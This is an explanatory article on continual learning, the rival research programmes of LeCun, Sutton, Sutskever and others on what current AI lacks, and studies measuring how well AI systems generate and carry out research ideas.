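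Definitions of continual learning differ on whether a model's notes count as learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* distinguishes learning within a conversation, in an external store and in the weights, and counts all three as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* also accepts changes outside the weights. Two respondents to the LessWrong survey thought the survey's definition seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes instructions for itself.

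The measurements also disagree. ACE did poorly on *Continual Learning Bench* but helped at every chain length in the email experiment. *Continual Learning Exam* counts passed assignments, so a more skilled model can score higher without learning any better. Asawa and colleagues designed their gain measure to avoid this confusion. Older tests have other weaknesses. *LibContinual* (2025) found that many established methods performed significantly worse without free access to old data and unlimited memory. Lai (2026), in *The Lie of the Average*, shows that average scores hide how strongly results depend on task order. Most comparisons also fix which weights a method may change, and Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) argue that they should vary this too.

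Implementation is still the larger part of the gap. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting precisely in 1989 and could test for it immediately, yet methods since then have only reduced it. The goal was also clear for the changed Wikipedia facts, but the best system still got most of them wrong. Avoiding forgetting is only part of continual learning, however, and tests of the rest came much later. Asawa and colleagues say that no high-quality benchmark for continual learning existed before they released theirs in June 2026. Until then, a laboratory could claim progress by improving recall, and nobody could easily show whether its system had become better at the work.

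Patel's video editor example is probably the most useful description of continual learning as a whole, because it specifies a job, a period and a person to compare the model with. The test would take six months to run, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

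## Research programmes built around a missing part

A laboratory that wants a model to learn on the job can give it better notes, change how it trains the weights, or build a different kind of system. The choice depends on why the laboratory thinks current models fall short. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever all think today's language models lack something basic, but they disagree about what it is, and each has helped to found a company to build the part he thinks is missing.

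### Soar and ACT-R

People have tried to design a mind part by part before. A cognitive architecture is a program that implements a general theory of the mind's fixed parts, such as its memory systems and the procedure that chooses the next action. Soar and ACT-R are two of the best known. In Soar, knowledge takes the form of if-then rules, which act on a small working memory that describes the current situation. For example, a rule might propose filling the kettle if the goal is to make tea and the kettle is empty. The architecture provides the procedure for applying rules, but someone still has to supply the knowledge about kettles.

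Lieto (2015), in *Some Epistemological Problems with the Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, called cognitive architectures "general structures without a general content". Researchers had tested them on learning, reasoning, attention and recognition, but usually built the knowledge for one task at a time. In the MindEye project, a group connected ACT-R to three large knowledge resources, including WordNet, a database of word meanings. The system had to recognise events in surveillance video, so the group loaded only the knowledge about events.

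Lieto argued that small stores of knowledge made the architectures hard to evaluate. Almost any method can find the relevant fact among the few hundred a task requires. A person finds it among everything they know, so success with a small store is weak evidence that an architecture retrieves knowledge as people do. He proposed linking the architectures to public databases such as DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia. He thought this would increase the amount of knowledge but not broaden its type, because such databases mostly define concepts by strict conditions, while people also rely on typical examples, such as a robin for "bird".

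Language models later absorbed a great deal of general knowledge from text without anyone entering it by hand. Soar's designers had specified its parts and got them running, but they lacked a way to fill them with knowledge. This was an implementation problem, but a list of the parts would not have shown how serious it was.

### The complaint that the field has no theory

In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) draw a different lesson from these projects. Peter Voss runs Aigo.ai and coined the term AGI in 2002 with Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. He and Jovanović think earlier cognitive architectures were too modular and inefficient, and lacked a deep theory of learning and cognition. They also think that even projects that aim at AGI seldom start from an explicit theory of what it requires.

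They call what happens without one the "Narrow AI Trap". A team under pressure to show progress uses its own intelligence to solve a benchmark. The program scores well, but only the programmers can adapt to a new problem. Benchmarks make this worse because an early version of a general system would probably do badly on them.

Voss and Jovanović are fairly confident about which abilities are needed. They list twelve requirements, including learning in real time, forming new concepts, unlearning outdated knowledge and controlling one's own thinking. They say the list is incomplete but covers the most essential abilities. So their complaint is mainly about how the abilities work together. A theory of how they do so would partly describe the goal and partly set out how to reach it.

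Voss and Jovanović thought in 2023 that language models were extremely unlikely to become AGI with minor enhancements, because the models reasoned unreliably and could not keep learning after training. The evidence since then is mixed. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved reasoning without any new theory of cognition, but continual learning has improved much less. Voss has a commercial interest in doubting language models, since he and Jovanović have proposed their own cognitive architecture.

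### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts how a system's surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) presented his case while he was the company's chief AI scientist. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials. LeCun argues that the teenager needs less practice because they already know how the physical world works, and can predict that a car might skid on snow without ever having driven on it.

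His design has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception misses and predicts possible future states.
- The cost module gives each state a single number for how bad it is. Designers fix one part of it, which covers things like damage and wasted energy. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
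- Short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

Suppose a driver approaches a junction and sees a car on the side road. The world model predicts that the other car may stop or pull out. A collision would be severe, so the actor slows down. The world model must represent both outcomes, because a single best guess would probably be that the other car stops.

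LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost and improve a plan step by step, much as training improves a network's weights. LeCun (2022) developed the design further in a position paper that June, which he described as a vision rather than a traditional technical paper.

### Predicting a representation instead of pixels

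LeCun hopes a machine will learn its world model mainly by watching video, as babies learn much about the world by observation. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why he rejects the obvious method, which is to predict the next frame from the previous ones as language models predict words. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is manageable. A model can't do this for video frames, because a colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has 256^196,608 possible versions, a number with more than 470,000 digits.

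That calculation is not decisive, because the number of possible pages of text is also astronomical. Language models handle this by predicting one token at a time, and developers have tried cutting video into small patches and treating those like words. LeCun says this doesn't work very well. His better argument is that many details of the next frame depend on information that the earlier frames don't contain. Nobody can predict exactly where each leaf on a roadside tree will be, and a driver doesn't need to, but a model scored on pixels is penalised for getting the leaves wrong.

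His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each piece of video into a representation, a set of numbers that describes it. A predictor then estimates the representation of the missing piece from that of the visible one. The encoder learns at the same time, so it can leave out details that are impossible to predict. An additional variable can represent the remaining uncertainty, and changing its value produces different possible futures. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as a shift from generative to predictive learning.

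LeCun compares this with astronomy. From Earth, some planets sometimes appear to move backwards, which makes their paths hard to predict. Representing Earth as another planet circling the Sun makes the problem much easier.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the idea to video on a large scale, with LeCun as one of the authors. They trained the model to minimise

‖P_φ(Δ_y, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

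where

- y is a video and x is the same video with some patches removed;
- E_θ is the encoder, with weights θ;
- P_φ is the predictor, with weights φ;
- Δ_y tells the predictor which patches are missing;
- ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual representations of those patches;
- sg and θ̄ are precautions against collapse.

### How a representation collapses

Collapse happens when the encoder ignores its input and always produces the same output. Prediction is then perfect and useless. Suppose the encoder multiplies its input by a weight w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The error in predicting y from x is

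|p·w·x − w·y|

Setting w to 0 reduces the error to zero for every video, although the representation no longer contains any information.

One remedy, VICReg, adds two penalties to the training objective. The first applies if any component of the representation varies too little from one input to another, as happens with w = 0, where the output never varies. The second discourages different components from carrying the same information. Without it, the encoder could avoid the first penalty by filling the whole representation with copies of one useful number.

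Assran and colleagues instead used a second encoder to calculate the target. Its weights θ̄ are a moving average of the main encoder's weights, so they change slowly. The stop-gradient operation, sg, prevents training from adjusting the target directly to reduce the error. In the example above, suppose x = 1, y = 2 and the second encoder's weight is 1, so the target is 2. If w = 1 and p = 2, the prediction is correct, and reducing w to 0 would raise the error from 0 to 2. This removes the immediate incentive to collapse, but collapse is still possible because the error would also be zero if both encoders had weights of 0.

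### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video and 1 million images. It did well at recognising movements. When tested on predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later, it included the correct action in its top five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over types of action. The previous best result was 27.6 per cent.

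Scaling helped here too, raising average accuracy on six classification tests by 4.0 points, to 88.2 per cent. More data contributed 1.0 point, a larger model 1.5 and longer training 0.8, and most of the rest came from longer clips at higher resolution. LeCun therefore disagrees with the language model companies partly about what to scale.

This first stage involved no actions. For the second, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included failed attempts and were not labelled by task or success. The predictor learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement. The resulting system is called V-JEPA 2-AC.

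To make the arm do something, a researcher gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system then works as follows:

1. It samples 800 possible movements.
2. It predicts the representation that each movement would lead to.
3. It measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the goal picture.
4. It samples new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds.
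5. It makes the chosen movement, looks at the result and plans again.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that were not in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour, after training Octo further on the full collection that the 62 hours came from. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

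| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, which is odd because the longer task includes a grasp. With only 20 attempts at each task, comparisons between tasks are rough. But on most tasks it beat Octo by enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

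A comparison with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, bears more directly on LeCun's argument. On the same graphics processor, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement while considering 80 candidates per round, and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds while considering 800. V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the cup in 80 per cent of attempts and the box in 50 per cent, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. This supports the claim that planning by predicting pixels takes a lot of computation. However, Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos themselves, in what they believed was the first reported attempt to control a robot with it, so a team with more experience of Cosmos might do better. Also, when the task was only to grasp the box, both systems succeeded in just 20 per cent of attempts.

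The arm needed a lot of help with longer tasks. For picking up and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system pursued the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4. With ten options at each step, planning all 18 steps at once would mean choosing among 10^18 sequences. The system's predictions also become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

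The camera's position also caused problems. The model has to work out from the image which way each movement will take the arm, and it can't always do this if the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the model rated a movement of about 5 centimetres highest. Replanning after every step compensates for errors like this, and the arm finished within 4 centimetres of its goal.

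### What LeCun leaves open

In 2022, Meta AI said researchers still had to work out how to train the design's critic, how to build and train its configurator, and how to use its short-term memory. It described training the world model as arguably the main challenge for AI over the coming decades.

V-JEPA 2 makes progress on perception and the world model. In the robot experiments, a picture of the goal took the place of the cost module, and people divided the task into stages, with pictures for the intermediate ones. LeCun wants a hierarchy of JEPAs to divide up tasks instead. The top-level model might predict that a cook making crêpes will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them, and fry the batter, while the bottom-level model would predict how the cook's hands move over a fraction of a second. The steps chosen at the top would become goals for the level below, replacing the intermediate pictures.

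LeCun told Manyika in their 2026 conversation that such hierarchies were still needed, and that deciding which level to use for a given problem was "a different story". He also said the field needed a few conceptual breakthroughs. The lack of such hierarchies is mostly an implementation gap, since their purpose is clear and researchers could test them by removing the intermediate pictures. The configurator is harder to classify because its intended role, preparing the other modules for any task, gives researchers little to measure.

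LeCun has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs. The company aims to build general world models that predict the effects of actions, perhaps beyond the physical world, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. An office worker might use one to plan how to enter a new market. For now, planning with world models works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Going from moving a cup to entering a market would be a large step, partly because the desired result can't be photographed in advance.

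Language models have also acquired some of what LeCun says they lack. He told Manyika that a pure language model doesn't search for a solution or plan with a model of its surroundings. But GPT-6 Astra did both when it wrote programs to play the ARC-AGI-3 games. The games consist of clean grids with fixed rules, so this is evidence about planning but only weak evidence about learning from a camera.

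### Sutton's Oak architecture

Sutton also wants world models and planning, but his main complaint is that current systems stop learning. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, he thinks developers put knowledge into models at design time instead of letting the models discover it. He also criticised hand-built knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson*. He proposes OaK, short for "options and knowledge", which Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) presents as a route to superintelligence through an agent's own experience.

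Oak is a procedure by which an agent invents its own abstractions. The agent needs to do this because the world is too complicated to describe in advance. Sutton said in a lecture at MIT that an agent has to "get more complex" while it is running (The Tech, 2026).

MIT CSAIL lists five steps in its summary of the lecture. Imagine a household robot that begins with only camera images and small motor movements:

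1. The agent creates a feature, a quantity it can calculate from what it observes. This might be the brightness of the room.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of achieving that feature, in this case making the room bright.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here the robot goes to the switch, presses it, and stops when the light comes on.
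4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts the situation the robot will be in afterwards.
5. It plans with this model, treating "turn on the light" as a single step.

The agent then makes new features from the ones it has, ranks them, and sets subproblems for the highest-ranked ones. The steps run in parallel and never end, so in principle the abstractions can keep getting more sophisticated until the computing power runs out.

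Learned options could help by reducing the number of sequences the robot has to search. If a goal takes 60 small movements and the robot has four choices at each, there are 4^60 possible sequences, or about 10^36. If the robot has learned ten options that each take about 20 movements, it can reach the same goal with three options, and there are only 1,000 ways to choose them. The large number of possible sequences also forced Assran and colleagues to supply intermediate pictures, whereas Sutton wants the agent to find the intermediate goals for itself.

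Oak also controls how fast different parts of the network learn by giving every weight its own step size, which sets how much an error changes that weight. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* explains that the agent learns these step sizes too, using a method called online cross-validation. In the earlier example of two tasks and two weights, a very small step size for w₁ and a larger one for w₂ would let the network learn task B with little damage to task A, but the agent would have to discover which weight to protect.

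Oak is a plan for a system that learns continually, and continual learning is also its weakest point. All of its components have to learn this way, so Oak depends on continual backpropagation, or some other remedy, working in very large networks. The first step is also difficult, because an agent with 1,000 features can combine them into 499,500 pairs, most of which are likely to be useless. The agent has to choose which pairs to build subproblems around before learning what solving those subproblems would bring.

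Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab is his former student Khurram Javed. Their target, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. They argue from a "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must always update its approximations. For the same reason they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

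LeCun and Sutton want many of the same abilities, including learned world models and planning at several levels, but they differ on how to produce them. LeCun would begin with a huge amount of video recorded by people, while Sutton wants the agent to learn from what it does itself. We would expect this pattern if the main obstacle were knowing how to produce the abilities rather than knowing which ones are needed.

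### Sutskever's unnamed principle

Sutskever thinks the problem is in how models learn. In his interview with Patel, he said the most fundamental problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Models do very well on difficult tests, but he gave the example of one that fixes a bug in a program and introduces another. When the user points out the second bug, the model fixes it and brings back the first.

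Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student partly because companies choose reinforcement learning problems that look like the tests they want their models to pass. He added that researchers don't yet understand what they mean by the gap between test scores and real performance. This is close to the view that the field doesn't know exactly what it is looking for.

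Patel asked separately why models need so much more data than people and why it is so hard to teach them what one wants. A researcher can mentor a student by showing their own thinking, without designing a reward for each lesson. Sutskever replied that people have a robust value function, a sense of how well they are doing before they see the final result. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A model with a good value function could abandon an unpromising line of reasoning after a thousand steps and learn from that immediately.

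DeepSeek had found it hard to train a value function, a network that judges unfinished answers. Sutskever accepted that this might be difficult but expected it to be possible with deep learning. However, he doesn't think a value function is the missing principle, because anything that can be done with one can also be done without it, only more slowly.

Sutskever argues for such a principle from evolution. People may see well because of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so LeCun's example of the teenage driver doesn't show that they have a better general way of learning. Sutskever remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, he reasons, they probably have a better general way of learning.

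The argument is plausible, but a person learning mathematics may reuse older abilities, such as spatial reasoning, that evolution did shape. Whether models generalise badly also depends on whether one counts their training. Astra's efficiency in the ARC-AGI-3 games looks like excellent generalisation only if its training is left out. By Transformer's count, Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, along with billions in simulation, and they still make mistakes that few people would.

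Sutskever said he had opinions about what the missing principle is but couldn't discuss them, because companies no longer share all their ideas freely. He takes the existence of people as proof that it can be done. A human neuron may do more computation than researchers assume, which might make it harder.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time Patel interviewed him, and it was doing only research. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that larger companies spread their computing power over many projects and products. He thought scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, so that there were now "more companies than ideas". He also thought a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do.

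Sutskever also questioned the goal. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make up for by learning. He therefore imagines a superintelligence as something like an extremely able 15-year-old who could learn any job. By default, his company would build this without selling weaker systems first, though he said the plan might change if it took too long or if the public needed to see powerful AI to understand it.

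LeCun doubts that anyone can make this kind of progress in secret. He told Manyika, without naming a company, that a small team working privately could not possibly produce AGI within a few years, because a problem this hard needs many scientists to test and criticise each other's ideas. Secrecy also makes Sutskever's case difficult to assess, because outsiders can examine his account of what is missing but not his proposed solution.

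### The laboratories that keep scaling

The largest laboratories are doing more than making the same models bigger. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that current systems still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and were inconsistent from one task to another. He also wanted a system that could invent a game as good as Go or a scientific hypothesis. He still expected AGI in three to five years. He could hold both views only if he thought researchers would soon find the methods, or that larger models would supply some of the abilities anyway. Models' reasoning has since improved very quickly.

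Google DeepMind has divided its effort between large language models and world models. In early 2025 it announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world". Unlike LeCun's design, JEPA, these models generate the scene itself, so the company can pursue a world model without accepting his view that predicting pixels is a mistake. If JEPA works better, a company of that size can presumably switch to it.

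Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have changed his emphasis. In January 2025 he claimed to know how to build AGI as people usually understand it. About fourteen months later he said he would bet that there was an undiscovered architecture that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and he suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, calls this a significant retreat and counts Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun among those who no longer believe scaling alone is enough.

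The two statements don't necessarily conflict. The MIT group estimates that moving from the LSTM to the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 350. Another gain of that size would be valuable even to someone who already had a route to AGI, because that route would then need far less computing power. Altman's remark would be a concession only if he thought AGI was out of reach without the new architecture, and he did not say that. But his earlier claim was a forecast that OpenAI's approach would work. It was not implementation knowledge in the sense used here, because no one had yet shown that the method reliably produced the result.

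Transformer makes the best practical case for these laboratories, which is that scaling still works and there is little hard evidence that it is about to stop. Language models may reach general intelligence before any of the alternatives are ready. A company that sells language models can also pay for research on their successors, whereas AMI Labs, Oak Lab and Safe Superintelligence depend much more on being right about what is missing.

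### What would count against each programme

The last column of the table gives a result that would be surprising if the programme's diagnosis were correct.

| Programme | What it takes to be missing | Architecture chosen | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar and ACT-R | a single structure for the mind's fixed parts | hand-designed memories and a procedure for choosing actions | the architecture gets broad general knowledge and still fails at everyday tasks |
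| Voss and Jovanović | a theory of how mental abilities work together | a cognitive architecture that learns concepts in real time | a language model learns lastingly on the job without such a theory |
| LeCun, AMI Labs | a world model learned mainly by observation | JEPA within a system of six modules | models that predict pixels or text plan equally well in unfamiliar physical settings, at similar cost |
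| Sutton, Oak Lab | continual learning and abstractions the agent makes itself | Oak | a system with fixed weights and written notes keeps improving at a job for as long as a person does |
| Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | a principle that lets models generalise as well as people | not public | scaling present methods produces a model that learns a new job from as little experience as a person needs |
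| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | more scale, and probably some new methods | transformers, alongside research on world models and possible successors | much larger models stop improving at the abilities they lack, while a smaller system with another design acquires them |

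## Automated AI research: ideas and execution measured separately

Sutskever was treating ideas as the scarce input when he said there were more companies than ideas. That claim is hard to check with human researchers, because whoever has an idea usually also does the work, and most failed ideas are never published. AI systems that do research make it easier to check, because a model can write a proposal for someone else to carry out, or do the work on a question that someone else chose.

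An idea for a method is different from the labour of coding it and running the experiments, and both are different from implementation knowledge. For example, the idea might be to have a model criticise its own answer before replying. A programmer can build that in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether it works reliably until the experiments have been run. All three concern how to produce an ability. People set the goal in every study below, so none of the studies tests whether a machine could work out which abilities general intelligence requires.

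### How experts rated untested ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers who study language technology. Each spent an average of five and a half hours writing one proposal for a new way of prompting a language model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones Claude had written.

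Across 298 reviews, the model's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The difference held whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The model's ideas also scored higher for excitement and slightly lower for feasibility, but neither difference was significant in every test.

The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top or bottom. The groups agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and hardly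 at all with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

The model produced 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, and the proportion of new ones kept falling as it generated more.

### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested some of these ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher received one idea, chosen at random within topics they preferred. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and wrote a short paper on what they found. Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after execution.

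| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

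Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. Researchers could adjust the details of an experiment but not the proposed method, and they made about three changes per idea for both kinds. Those working on the model's ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on average, but reviewers rated the code equally good for both kinds. Six of the model's proposals called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced the judges with automatic scoring to save money. Leaving those six out did not change the result.

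Si and colleagues found a better explanation in the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed. One called an idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. Afterwards, reviewers could see that the method brought little improvement, cost a lot to run, or had been compared only with weak alternatives. In most cases, scores before the experiments only weakly predicted scores afterwards, and the model's proposals that had seemed most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the others.

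Selection may account for some of the fall. Another program had compared the model's proposals in pairs and kept the ones it judged better on paper, whereas the human ideas had not been filtered this way. Proposals chosen for how convincing they sound are likely to do somewhat worse in practice than their descriptions suggest.

The study covers one kind of research, and its scores are out of date because the model is from 2024. The time each step took is still informative. A person wrote a proposal in a few hours and the model took much less time, while testing 43 proposals took about 4,400 hours.

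### Models that learn from results

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that automates the testing of research ideas in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. The system turns a model's ideas into code, runs many experiments at once and reports the results. They gave it two tasks. The first was to improve GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train DeepSeek-R1, for training a small model in mathematics. The second was to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible.

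Whether an idea ran successfully depended heavily on which model coded it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84 per cent of its own ideas for the mathematics task to run and produce a result. When GPT-5 coded Claude's ideas, only 42 per cent did. Someone who saw only the final scores might have blamed the ideas rather than the coding.

Si and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search. In each round, the model received earlier ideas with their results, wrote variations on the successful ones, and proposed some completely different ones. The share of variations grew over the rounds.

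| Task | Starting method | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Language model, training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

GPT-5 found better methods when it saw the results of earlier rounds than when it proposed the same number of ideas without seeing any results. But two of the three models stopped improving early.

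The human comparisons differ greatly between the two tasks. On the mathematics task, the search narrowly beat the best student in a Stanford course. On the other task, its best method took more than nine times as long as the best from a public contest in which people had been building on one another's improvements. The winning mathematics recipe was fairly modest. The model found that GRPO worked better here without its clip, which limits how much one batch can change the model being trained, and then tuned the settings carefully.

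Using the results as a reward worked less well. Si and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to propose better ideas for both tasks. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25 to 34 per cent, counting ideas that failed to run as zero, but the best idea in each batch did not improve. On the language model task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end. The model had learned to propose ideas that were safe and easy to code. Yue and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in reasoning models, but it does more harm in research, where one excellent idea is worth more than many acceptable ones.

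All of these experiments used small models. Si and colleagues point out that the winning ideas may not help larger models. This is a reasonable worry, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

### Two unpublished questions

Both of those tasks had a number to improve, but many research questions don't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions. Each was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far anyone can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data has shifted away from what a model is used to.

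For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate allowance for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same problems, then graded the results.

The agents handled the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The researchers had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

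The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the work went wrong after the first test results. The agent working on shifted data tried six approaches, mostly with artificial examples, and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

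A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts. It never recommended accepting one, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

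Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent failed in much the same way, except that it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have released most of the material so that others can check their interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

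The agents could propose methods and run experiments, but they could not turn the results into reliable knowledge about what works. The team disagrees about why. Some members blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor judgement or a habit of getting locked into one approach.

### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures look far more impressive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But it found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

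These statements are easy to reconcile. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up S when a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, a 100-day project would take 55 days, with 5 for coding and 50 for everything else. That is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so faster coding alone can at most double the speed.

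| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 10 times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |

The last row doesn't necessarily describe Anthropic, because the company reported a share of its code, not of its researchers' time. A model may write most of the code while people spend their days deciding what to build and checking the results. If the extra checking added 10 days to the project above, the speed-up would fall from 1.8 to about 1.5.

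A weakness of Amdahl's law is that it assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If code takes almost no effort to write, they may try experiments they would otherwise have skipped, and some of those may replace slower ways of answering a question. The formula does not account for that benefit.

All of these figures come from a company describing its own product, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the research Claude had led. Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's claims either. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page document released with the model doesn't mention this. According to OpenAI data reported by Help Net Security in September, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks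 that lasted four to eight hours.

### Judgement, computing power or review

Researchers disagree about what the main constraint is if it is no longer writing code. One candidate is research judgement, which includes choosing a fair test and knowing whether a negative result means the idea is bad or the experiment was too small. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of "taste" in AI agents as one reason that human labour might continue to limit progress. Kirgis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that judgement is the constraint, since their agents had money and time to spare.

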